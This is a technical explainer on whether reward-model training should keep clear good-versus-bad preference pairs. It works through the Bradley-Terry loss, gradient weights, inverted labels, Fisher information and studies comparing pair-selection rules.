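# Good-versus-bad answer pairs in reward-model training: whether to keep them

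## What is a good-versus-bad pair, and what does a reward model do with it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of language models use one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or well-judged reply, but most people can say which of two replies is better. Developers collect these comparisons, train the reward model to match them, and then use its scores to improve the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is still one of several stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

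Reward models are trained on *preference pairs*. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, of which a judge preferred one (the *chosen* answer) to the other (the *rejected* answer). In a good-versus-bad pair, or *clear pair*, the rejected answer is plainly bad, and almost any competent judge would make the same choice. In a *close pair*, the two answers are similar in quality and competent judges often disagree. Clear pairs are cheap to label and their labels are usually right, but researchers have reached conflicting results on how much a reward model learns from them and whether it sometimes learns the wrong thing.

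### How developers make the pairs

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, two answers and a label, but the datasets otherwise have little in common. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that they range from about 10,000 to 300,000 examples and differ in subject matter, in who wrote the answers and in who judged them.

In the original arrangement, a developer samples two answers from one model, which differ because sampling is random, and a human rater picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual ways of recording these preferences. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Most developers then discard how strongly the rater preferred an answer and keep only which one the rater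 preferred. Raters can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked between four and nine per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, some much clearer than others. The difference between first and ninth place is probably clear, while fourth and fifth are probably close.

A second language model can also judge the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one.

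Sometimes a fixed rule can decide which answer is better. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares candidate answers to legal questions on a hierarchy of criteria, starting with whether the system should have answered. If the retrieved documents do not contain the answer, abstaining ranks above attempting an answer. Of the 3,600 comparisons made with this rule, 1,220 did not end in a tie and became preference pairs.

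"Chosen" means only "better than the other answer", whoever or whatever does the judging. Lambert points out that both answers may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. A pair is therefore clear when one answer is much better than the other, even if neither is excellent.

### From pairs to scores

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. They add a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs one number. To connect that number to the labels they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives every answer a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is the exponential of the score r, this becomes

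P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Each training step changes the network's weights to raise the margin, and this push weakens as the margin grows.

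The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and no fixed score means "acceptable".

A trained reward model has two main uses. One is reinforcement learning. The *policy*, the language model that developers want to improve, writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the quantity to maximise as the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy producing the sort of text on which the scores are accurate.

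The other use is best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. The developer can do this while a user waits, with no further training, or can collect the winners and fine-tune the policy on them. In both uses the answers come from a policy that is already fairly competent, so the reward model often has to distinguish between several decent answers as well as detect very bad ones.

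A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It uses the same loss, but replaces each answer's score with a measure of how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under a frozen copy of the starting policy. Much of the recent research on clear and close pairs uses DPO. Because DPO trains a text generator rather than a scorer, those results may not hold for reward models.

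### A clear pair and a close pair

| | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | Where does the woman who reads the local evening news live? | I can't help find someone's home address. The station's viewer desk will pass on a message to her. | She lives at 14 Alder Close, the house with the green door, and is usually home by eight. |
| Close pair | Help me plan a vegetable garden. | Happy to. How much sun does the plot get? | Sure. Is the plot sunny or mostly in shade? |

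The pairs in the table are invented, but Wang and colleagues found a pair similar to each in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. A refusal to give a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher on average than an answer that disclosed it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin means odds of roughly 9,500 to one in favor of the refusal. Two clarifying questions about an outdoor running routine differed by an average of 0.0027, which means nearly even odds.

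### Quality gap, stated strength and margin

People call a pair "easy" or "hard" in at least three senses, and much confusion in this literature comes from mixing them up. The *quality gap* is how much better the chosen answer really is. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers estimate it from raters, a judge model or a reward model they trust. The *stated strength* is the rating the rater selects, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". The *margin* depends on the reward model being trained and changes from one training step to the next. Even the address pair may have a margin near zero before training and will probably have a large one afterward, though the answers have not changed.

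A pair that is easy for people to judge can be hard for a reward model. For example, two answers to the question "How many days separate 3 March from 10 April?" might be identical except that one gives 38 and the other 36. Anyone with a calendar can tell that 38 is right, but a small reward model may well score the answers almost equally because they differ only in the arithmetic.

A strong stated preference from one rater is poor evidence of a large quality gap. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. In 11% of the pairs, some annotators called one answer *significantly* better while others said the same of the other answer. Most of the disagreements came from taste (such as preferred length or format) or from prompts whose meaning was unclear, not from careless rating. Reward models reflected little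 of this disagreement. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public model, gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed and 0.76 where most of them had called a tie.

Studies of "difficulty" choose among these measures, often for convenience. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a DPO study, uses the difference between a judge model's two ratings because the dataset already contains them. It lists a reward model's margin, the DPO loss and the distance between the two texts as alternatives. Text distance looks like the weakest stand-in for the quality gap, since the answers in the calendar example have nearly identical wording but differ greatly in quality. Shen and colleagues measured text distance as a property of datasets and found that paired answers in HH-RLHF resemble each other much more than those in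 UltraFeedback, a popular dataset judged by a model.

The averaged margins of Wang and colleagues also estimate the quality gap. The estimate is reasonable, but all ten models learned from the same labels and could make the same mistakes.

### Where clear pairs come from

The easiest way to get such pairs is to take the good answers from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of open models, built DPO data for 200,000 prompts this way, without anyone judging the individual pairs. Every chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size.

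That shortcut is imprecise because a gap between two models is only an average. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the difference in capability between the generating models from the difference in quality within one pair, and stress that the latter can vary enormously across pairs from the same two models. The average quality gap does increase with the capability gap. On a five-point scale for how well each reasoning step follows from the last, it was 0.96 between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion one, and 2.08 between a 49-billion model and the same 3-billion model.

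When the two models are closer in size, many labels will be wrong. Geng and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better 80.5% of the time. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked similar labels against known correct answers. Among pairs where this check could distinguish the two answers, the labels were right for 84.5% to 89.1% on search tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. About a third of those reasoning pairs therefore had an *inverted label*, which marks the worse answer as chosen. The check could distinguish the answers in fewer than a quarter of all pairs, so the error rate for the rest is unknown.

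Drawing every pair from the same two models may also limit what a model can learn from the data. In the DPO experiments of *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a mixed preference set raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks by 3.18 points, while pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's raised it by 0.17. This result comes from one small model, trained as a policy rather than a reward model, but it suggests that a wide gap between answers may not be enough to make a dataset useful.

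Another way to make good-versus-bad pairs is to sample many answers to a prompt, score them and pair the best with the worst. The gap between the two tends to widen with more samples. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a strict version of this method to build data for training a policy. The rejected answer must have definite flaws, the score difference must pass a threshold, and only the four pairs with the widest gaps are kept for each prompt. Without such rules, the contrast is much less clear. UltraFeedback pairs the best-rated answer with a random lower-rated one, and Pang and colleagues found that about half its pairs differ by less than one rating point.

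A developer can also spoil an answer on purpose. In a common method that Lambert describes for instruction-following, the developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with G, asks again without that condition, and pairs the two poems under the first prompt. The second poem may be good verse, but it breaks the instruction, so there is little doubt that it should be labeled the worse answer. Spoiling lets the developer control which flaw separates the answers. But if it also introduces some other difference, the reward model can learn to score answers by that difference.

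Safe-versus-unsafe pairs, like the one about the newsreader, are the last common source. Many are among the clearest pairs, but annotators disagree about refusals more often than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues list refusals among the recurring causes of disagreement, and a fifth of the disagreements they classified in MultiPref involved two different ways of refusing the same request. A refusal paired with a harmless, helpful answer to an edgy question may not be a clear pair, whatever its label.

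### Two decisions for the dataset designer

Someone assembling data for a reward model will usually find clear good-versus-bad pairs in it already, and has to decide whether to keep them. The pairs have already been paid for, so keeping them only adds computing time and whatever harm they do. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the main worry, which is that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach crude preferences about refusals or format and nothing about subtle truthfulness. This worry applies to datasets made up entirely of such pairs, so it does not by itself justify deleting them from a mixed dataset.

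Whether to pay for more good-versus-bad pairs is a separate decision, since the same budget could buy something else. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at $1 to more than $10, and of one label from a leading AI model at under a cent. AI labels are least reliable on close pairs. *VA-Judger* (2026), a paper on a reward model for generated video with sound, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 pairs of similar quality. It matched human judgements only 60% of the time, so people labelled all 9,146 of the paper's hard pairs. A designer who buys human labels for clear pairs is paying far more for labels that an AI model could probably have supplied.

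## Why is a clearly better answer usually safe to train on?

A clear pair is usually safe to train on because its label is very likely right and it stops changing the reward model once the model ranks it correctly. Both reasons follow from the Bradley-Terry loss, which also implies two limits. A clear pair with an inverted label changes the model more than almost any other pair in the dataset, and beyond a certain gap, even a correctly labeled pair adds little training signal.

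### How often the label is wrong

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly. Measure the quality gap as the difference between the two answers' true scores, so that a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better answer. A judge then picks the better answer with probability σ(gap), and the chance of an inverted label is what remains:

P(inverted) = 1 − σ(gap) = σ(−gap)

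The probability of an inverted label is 38% at a gap of 0.5, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. Among 10,000 pairs, about 3,800 labels would be inverted if every gap were 0.5, and about 180 if every gap were 4.

Inverted labels on close pairs are evidence that the answers are close, not a defect in themselves. If 62% of labels favour one kind of answer and 38% the other, the margin that fits them best is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, which is the true gap. But it takes a great many labels to tell 62% from 50%, while a handful are enough to show which answer is better when the gap is 4.

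A wrong label on a near-tie also does little harm, because the two answers are almost equally good. The expected loss in quality from trusting a single label is the chance that the label is inverted multiplied by the gap. This loss is 0.19 at a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.28 near a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. Clear pairs are therefore low-risk by this measure too, and single labels are riskiest on pairs with a modest difference.

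Under the formula, judges err only because answers are close. Real raters also misread prompts and click the wrong button, and these slips keep the error rate above a minimum however large the gap. A 2% slip rate roughly doubles the share of inverted labels at a gap of 4, to 3.7%, and multiplies it by nine at a gap of 6. The arithmetic above is therefore a best case for very clear pairs, and the agreement rates in the next section are a better guide to real judges.

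### Why a learned pair stops pushing

Write m for the margin. The loss on one pair is −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + exp(−m)). Its slope with respect to m is

−exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −σ(−m)

A training step moves the network's weights against the slope. By the chain rule, the push from one pair is

push = σ(−m) × (gradient of r_chosen − gradient of r_rejected)

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. The factor in front, the *gradient weight*, is the same function as the chance of an inverted label, but evaluated at the model's current margin instead of the true gap.

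| Lead the model gives the better answer | Gradient weight if the label is right | Gradient weight if the label is inverted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 403 |

An untrained reward model scores the two answers in most pairs about equally, so nearly every pair starts with a weight near 0.5. Once the model scores the better answer in a correctly labelled pair 4 points higher, the pair's weight falls to 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of its starting value. The singer's-address pair from Wang and colleagues, with its average margin of 9.16, has a weight of about 0.0001. About 4,800 such pairs together have the same weight as one pair on which the model is undecided. A developer can therefore leave thousands of them in a dataset with little effect on the model, though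 each takes as much computation to process as any other pair.

A pair's weight depends on the margin when the pair comes up in training. Lambert notes that developers most commonly train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so they usually use each pair only once. A clear pair has a small weight only if the model has learned from earlier pairs how to rank that kind of pair. The first refusal pair in a dataset of essay feedback will probably have a weight near 0.5, however obvious it looks to a person, and that is desirable because the model has something to learn from it.

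The gradient weight is also only one factor in a pair's influence on training. The bracket tends to be larger when the two answers differ a lot, as clear pairs often do, so a weight of 0.018 may understate a clear pair's influence. Developers usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every pair in a dataset has a tiny weight, Adam enlarges the steps to compensate. The small weight therefore reduces a clear pair's influence only relative to other pairs, and it gives less protection in a dataset of only clear pairs.

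### What an inverted clear pair does

If a reward model correctly scores the better answer 4 points higher, inverting the label makes the margin −4 and the gradient weight σ(4), or 0.982, which is about 55 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair with the same lead. For a lead of m, this ratio is σ(m)/σ(−m) = exp(m), so the better the model has learned the distinction, the more strongly an inverted label pushes it to unlearn it.

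Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a true gap of 4, and a model gives the better answer a lead of exactly 4. About 982 labels are right, and each pushes the lead up with a weight of 0.018, for a total of 17.7. About 18 are inverted, and each pushes the lead down with a weight of 0.982, also for a total of 17.7. The two totals cancel, so the model stays at the correct margin, but fewer than 2% of the labels supply half of all the pushing.

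The same balance gives the effect of any error rate. Suppose a share e of the labels is inverted among pairs so alike that the model cannot tell which ones. The average loss stops falling when

(1 − e) × σ(−m) = e × σ(m)

Dividing gives exp(m) = (1 − e)/e, so the learned margin settles at

m = ln((1 − e) / e)

Even if the true gap is 6, the margin cannot settle above 4.6 with 1% of labels inverted, 2.9 with 5%, or 2.2 with 10%. GPT-4o's judgments differed from about a fifth of the labels that Geng and colleagues got by pairing two small models. If those judgments were right and the errors were spread evenly, a reward model trained on those pairs could learn an average margin of only about 1.4.

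As long as fewer than half the labels are inverted, the better answer still gets the higher score, so best-of-N selection still picks it over the worse one. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive because it balances the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the better answer by exp(m), where m is the score gap between the two answers. That factor is 99 when 1% of the labels are inverted and 9 when 10% are. If the starting model discloses an address half the time, the policy trained with 10% of labels inverted would still disclose it one time in ten.

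The damage can be much worse when each item has few comparisons. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, a 2021 paper on learning rewards from comparisons of an agent's recorded behaviour, first gave each recording its own Bradley-Terry score. A single incorrect label often reordered the ranking dramatically, and the researchers switched to a least-squares method that withstood such mistakes better. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs using shared network weights, so one bad label should matter far less. It could still do serious damage for rare kinds of prompt, where the model may have only a dozen pairs to learn from.

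These errors at least stand out. An inverted pair with a margin of −4 has a loss of 4.02, while the same pair labelled correctly has a loss of 0.018. A developer who sorts the training set by loss will find the inverted pair near the top, mixed with correctly labelled pairs that the model has misjudged.

### How much one comparison can teach

A harmless pair may still not be useful. Statisticians use *Fisher information* to measure how precisely data can determine a parameter. Information from independent comparisons adds up, and with enough of them the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

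The simplest reward model has one parameter. Let each answer have a single measured feature x, perhaps the number of correct facts in it, and let the score be w × x, with a true weight w of 1. If two answers differ by d in this feature, the true gap is also d. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to w gives the information in one comparison:

information = d² × p × (1 − p), where p = σ(d)

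| Gap | Chance of an inverted label | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.09 | 1,130 |

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when judges are equally likely to pick either answer, and it shrinks as their choice becomes predictable, because an expected result provides little information. The factor d², however, grows with the difference between the answers, because a small error in w then causes a large error in the predicted odds. The product of the two factors peaks near a gap of 2.4, where judges pick the better answer about 92% of the time.

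In this model, fairly clear pairs are therefore much more informative than near-ties. One comparison at a gap of 2 gives about as much information as seven at a gap of 0.5. Any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 gives at least half of the peak information, so a developer does not need to target an exact gap. Extremely clear pairs add little, though a comparison at a gap of 6 still gives slightly more information than one at 0.5.

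This ranking depends on the score gap matching the difference between the answers, but when the score combines several features, very different answers can score the same. Suppose that the score also rewards brevity, that the weight on accuracy is already known, and that both true weights are 1. A pair that differs by 2 in brevity alone has a gap of 2 and carries 0.42 units of information about the weight on brevity. If the longer answer is also more accurate by 2, the gap is zero, p is 0.5, and the information about brevity rises to 4 × 0.25, or 1.0. A close pair provides almost no information if its answers are nearly identical, but if they are very different it can provide more than any clear pair in the table, because it shows how judges trade one virtue against another.

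### Studies that choose pairs by information

The formula is a one-dimensional case of the one in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a study of which pairs to send to annotators. With many features, d² becomes a matrix built from the differences between the two answers' features, and the factor p × (1 − p) stays. The paper recommends a wide variety of feature differences and "moderate reward differences". It compares an obvious pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. In the one-parameter model, with a "moderate" difference, the better answer is clearer than the word suggests.

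Their preferred method, D-optimal design, picks the batch of pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant measures how precisely all the weights can be estimated together from the labels, so a twentieth pair that differs in the same way as the first nineteen adds little. They compared this method with several simpler rules, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and answers from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of up to 20,000 candidates, labeled those pairs with a public reward model instead of human labelers, and retrained a small network on the enlarged dataset.

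Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal selection, or by a variant that accounts for earlier labels, ranked new answers best and gave the most stable results. They beat models trained on pairs with a predicted probability nearest to 0.5 and models trained on pairs with the largest predicted difference in score. This fits the table, where information is low at both ends, but it is only loose support because the D-optimal rules, unlike the two simpler ones, also selected for variety.

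An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reaches a similar recommendation from an error bound. Very clear pairs are good evidence of which answer is better, but they give a poor estimate of how much better it is. To recover the difference in scores, a model has to convert a win probability p back into log-odds, which magnifies any error in p by 1/(p × (1 − p)). This factor is about 5 when the scores differ by 1 and 57 when they differ by 4, so an error of half a percentage point in p shifts the estimated difference by about 0.03 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

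Other researchers have deliberately looked for wide gaps between the two answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that pairs with a large predicted difference should have more reliable labels. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this at a larger scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models, used different rules to pick two of them, and had a language model judge the pair. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows each rule's gain over a starting score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

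| Rule for picking two answers | Gain |
|---|---|
| DeltaUCB: the widest gap that the current uncertainty allows | 0.339 |
| MaxMin: the best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.318 |
| InfoMax: the pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.297 |
| Random | 0.278 |
| DTS: two answers that each might be the best | 0.224 |
| DeltaQwen: always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0.100 |

Pairs with wide gaps did best, and pairs of two strong answers did worse than random ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this partly to cleaner labels, as the Bradley-Terry arithmetic would predict. But the DeltaQwen pairs, which also had a wide average gap, did worst by far. The researchers blame a lack of variety, because DeltaQwen always compares the same two models, and they credit variety for the good results of random selection. The DeltaQwen pairs gave the best average of any rule when used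 for DPO, so their success in DPO didn't predict how well they would work for training a reward model.

Picking the widest predicted gap failed in one study and succeeded in the other, but the studies used somewhat different rules and different candidates. The rule in *Reviving The Classics* uses only predicted scores, while DeltaUCB also favours uncertainty, which steers it towards pairs whose outcome the model has not yet learned. One study had ten candidate answers from a single model, and the other had answers from 30 models. Neither study varied the gap while holding variety constant, so neither shows which gap is best for a real reward model.

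Zhao and Jun (2026) make a theoretical case for the opposite choice in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They argue that if the goal is to rank every pair in a collection correctly, labels should go to the near-ties. Their simple method keeps a confidence interval for the score difference of each pair. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the pair's order is settled, however wide the interval is. The next label goes to the pair whose interval is furthest from settling the order.

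In an example from the paper, there are d pairs, and labeling one gives no information about the others. All but one have a score difference of 1, and the last has a tiny difference ε. A rule that shrinks every interval equally needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while the paper's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the paper's rule needs 200.

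The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. Zhao and Jun treat misordering a near-tie as just as bad as misordering a clear pair, and a near-tie needs many labels before its order is certain. A developer who cares about how much quality is lost through mistakes would collect far fewer labels for near-ties. Both sides agree that a few labels are enough to settle a clear pair and that further labels on the same distinction are wasted.

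### Why scores can grow without limit

If clear pairs all have correct labels and no pair contradicts another, no finite scores minimize the loss. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the simplest case, in which player A beats player B in all five of their games. If A wins each game with probability p, the chance of that record is p⁵, which is largest when p is 1. Under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in strength, but five games are too few to show that B can never win.

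By Ford's classical condition, Bradley-Terry strengths have finite maximum-likelihood estimates only if, for every division of the competitors into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Preference datasets fail this test badly if every answer has its own strength, because most answers appear in just one pair and so have either never lost or never won. A reward model avoids the problem only to the extent that it computes all its scores from shared weights and those weights cannot fit every label.

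Statisticians call the data *completely separated* when some setting of the parameters ranks every observed winner strictly above its loser, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains. Suppose a reward model has reached such a setting, with a margin of 1 on every pair and a loss of 0.31. Doubling all the scores doubles the margins and cuts the loss to 0.13, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.02. Scaling up the scores always lowers the loss further, even though the order of the answers never changes.

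Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when plain gradient descent trains a linear model on separable data, the weights grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If the smallest margin is about 7 after 1,000 steps, reaching 14 takes about a million.

They also proved that the direction of the weights, which decides how the model ranks answers, converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This happens because pairs with smaller margins get more weight in the gradient. A close pair with a margin of 2 gets 6.6 times the weight of a clear pair with a margin of 4. Once the scores have grown so that the margins are 5 and 10, the ratio is about 150. In the limit, only the pairs with the smallest margins matter, so a developer could delete the others without changing the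 final ranking.

That is the strongest version of the claims that clear pairs are harmless and that they are useless. Neither claim carries over directly to a real reward model. The proof covers only linear models and one restricted kind of deep network, and Soudry and colleagues point out that optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different solution. Training for a single pass over the data also stops long before the limit, while clear pairs still affect the weights.

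Stopping training early keeps scores finite, and so does a ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the strengths to the loss. As a more intuitive alternative, Glickman proposes adding a small imaginary fraction of a win to each side of every comparison. With half a win added to each side, the record of 5 to 0 becomes 5.5 to 0.5, and the estimated gap falls from infinity to ln 11, or about 2.4. Label smoothing, covered in a later section, applies much the same idea to reward models.

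The labels on close pairs contradict one another, so no setting of the weights can satisfy them all, which limits how far the shared scores can grow. A dataset of only clear pairs lacks this limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. It adds a penalty whose pull grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p) as the preference probability p approaches 1, so the best fit always lies at a finite margin.

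### A learning guarantee that assumes clear preferences

Everything so far has concerned simple models or single pairs. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on *regret* for deep networks. Regret is the true quality lost, on average, when a developer picks the answer the reward model scores highest for each prompt instead of the best one.

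The bound is tighter if preferences are clear, meaning that a judge is rarely close to evenly split between the best answer and an alternative. The paper measures this clarity with a number α between 0 and 1. The share of prompts on which the judge's chance of preferring the best answer to some alternative is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). Halving t halves the permitted share of these ambiguous prompts when α is 0.5 and divides it by 16 when α is 0.8. As α approaches 1, the permitted share approaches zero.

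If the squared error in the learned scores is E, regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). The exponent is 1/3 with no assumption about clarity (α = 0) and 1 in the clearest case (α = 1). Ignoring the constants, an E of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 with no assumption, 0.10 at α = 0.5, and 0.01 in the clearest case. If an improvement in the bound takes 10 times as many comparisons in the clearest case, the same improvement can take 1,000 times as many without the assumption.

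Luo and colleagues present this as support for high-quality comparison data with clear preferences, but the theorem is narrower. The assumption makes a given inaccuracy matter less, because a reward model with slightly wrong scores will still pick the best answer when that answer is far ahead. It does not reduce E, so the learned scores are no more accurate. The assumption is about the prompts and answers the model will face in deployment, so deleting close pairs from the training set would not change which of those decisions are close.

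The proof's other assumptions are consistent with earlier results. True scores must lie within a finite range, which rules out infinite gaps. The bound on E worsens as that range widens, because its denominator contains the smallest value of p × (1 − p), which is about 50 times smaller if gaps can reach 8 than if they stop at 4. The data must also compare every kind of answer with the others often enough. If some kinds hardly ever appear, the guarantee fails however many pairs there are, much as the DeltaQwen pairs failed in practice.

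The paper simulates training on ambiguous labels. Each artificial prompt is a list of ten random numbers with two possible answers, whose true scores differ by 0 to 4. The researchers took 16,384 comparisons, replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of them with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and trained a small network on the full set. As the share of ambiguous labels increased, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs. The same happened with other formulas for the true scores and with a different model of how judges choose.

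The formula for inverted labels explains most of this. The replacement probabilities average one half, so about half of those labels are inverted. For pairs with a true gap of 4, replacing 10% of the probabilities lowers the best-fitting margin to 2.6, replacing half lowers it to 1.05, and replacing 80% to 0.39. The better answer still scores higher, but by so little that a network trained on a limited sample will often get the order wrong.

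The simulation therefore tests bad labels on pairs with every size of quality gap, including very clear ones. Real close pairs are different, because a label near 50:50 is accurate when the answers are about equally good. The experiment also has no comparison in which the ambiguous pairs were deleted, which at the 80% level would have left about 3,300 clean ones. It is good evidence that a reward model performs worse when clear pairs lose their reliable labels, but it doesn't show whether close pairs do any harm.

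## What happens when a reward model is trained on clear pairs alone, or without them?

On real preference data, reward models trained on only the clearer pairs have often matched or beaten models trained on the whole dataset. Models trained on only the least clear pairs have done no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. But much of this evidence comes from HH-RLHF, where researchers estimated the quality gap in each pair with reward models trained on the same labels. The pairs with the lowest estimates include many with inverted labels as well as close pairs, so the poor results are weak evidence against close pairs with correct labels.

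### Ranking a dataset by preference strength

In an early experiment from January 2024, Wang and colleagues ranked the pairs in HH-RLHF by *preference strength*, the average margin over their ten reward models. Strength was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on those labels. In one such pair, with a strength of −5.86, the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer only remarks that the question is tough, while the rejected answer gives a paragraph of sensible advice.

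To check whether strength reflects the quality of the labels, the researchers sorted about 17,000 validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on, by strength into groups of 500, or about 3% each. They then had GPT-4 judge each pair afresh. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the strongest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the weakest group. GPT-4's judgments are imperfect, but on another task the same researchers found that it agreed with human judges 91% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 93% of the time.

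The pairs at the very bottom of this ranking mostly have inverted labels. GPT-4 preferred the rejected answer in five out of six of them, whereas it should have agreed with about half of the labels if the pairs were merely close. The close pairs lie higher, around a strength of zero.

### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues then cut the sorted training set into ten equal parts of about 15,000 pairs. They trained a separate reward model on each part, starting from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and measured how often its preferences matched the validation labels.

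| Part of the training set | Strength | Accuracy on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | Below zero | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | Around zero | About 50% |
| Next 50% | Positive | Well above 50% |
| Strongest 10% | Highest | Well above 50%, but not the best |

They also trained models on larger and larger parts of the ranking. When they started from the weak end, they needed a lot of clear data to overcome the damage done by the weakest pairs. When they started from the strong end and left out the inverted labels, validation accuracy held steady during training. A model trained on the whole dataset peaked after about 4,500 steps, near the end of its first pass, and then got worse.

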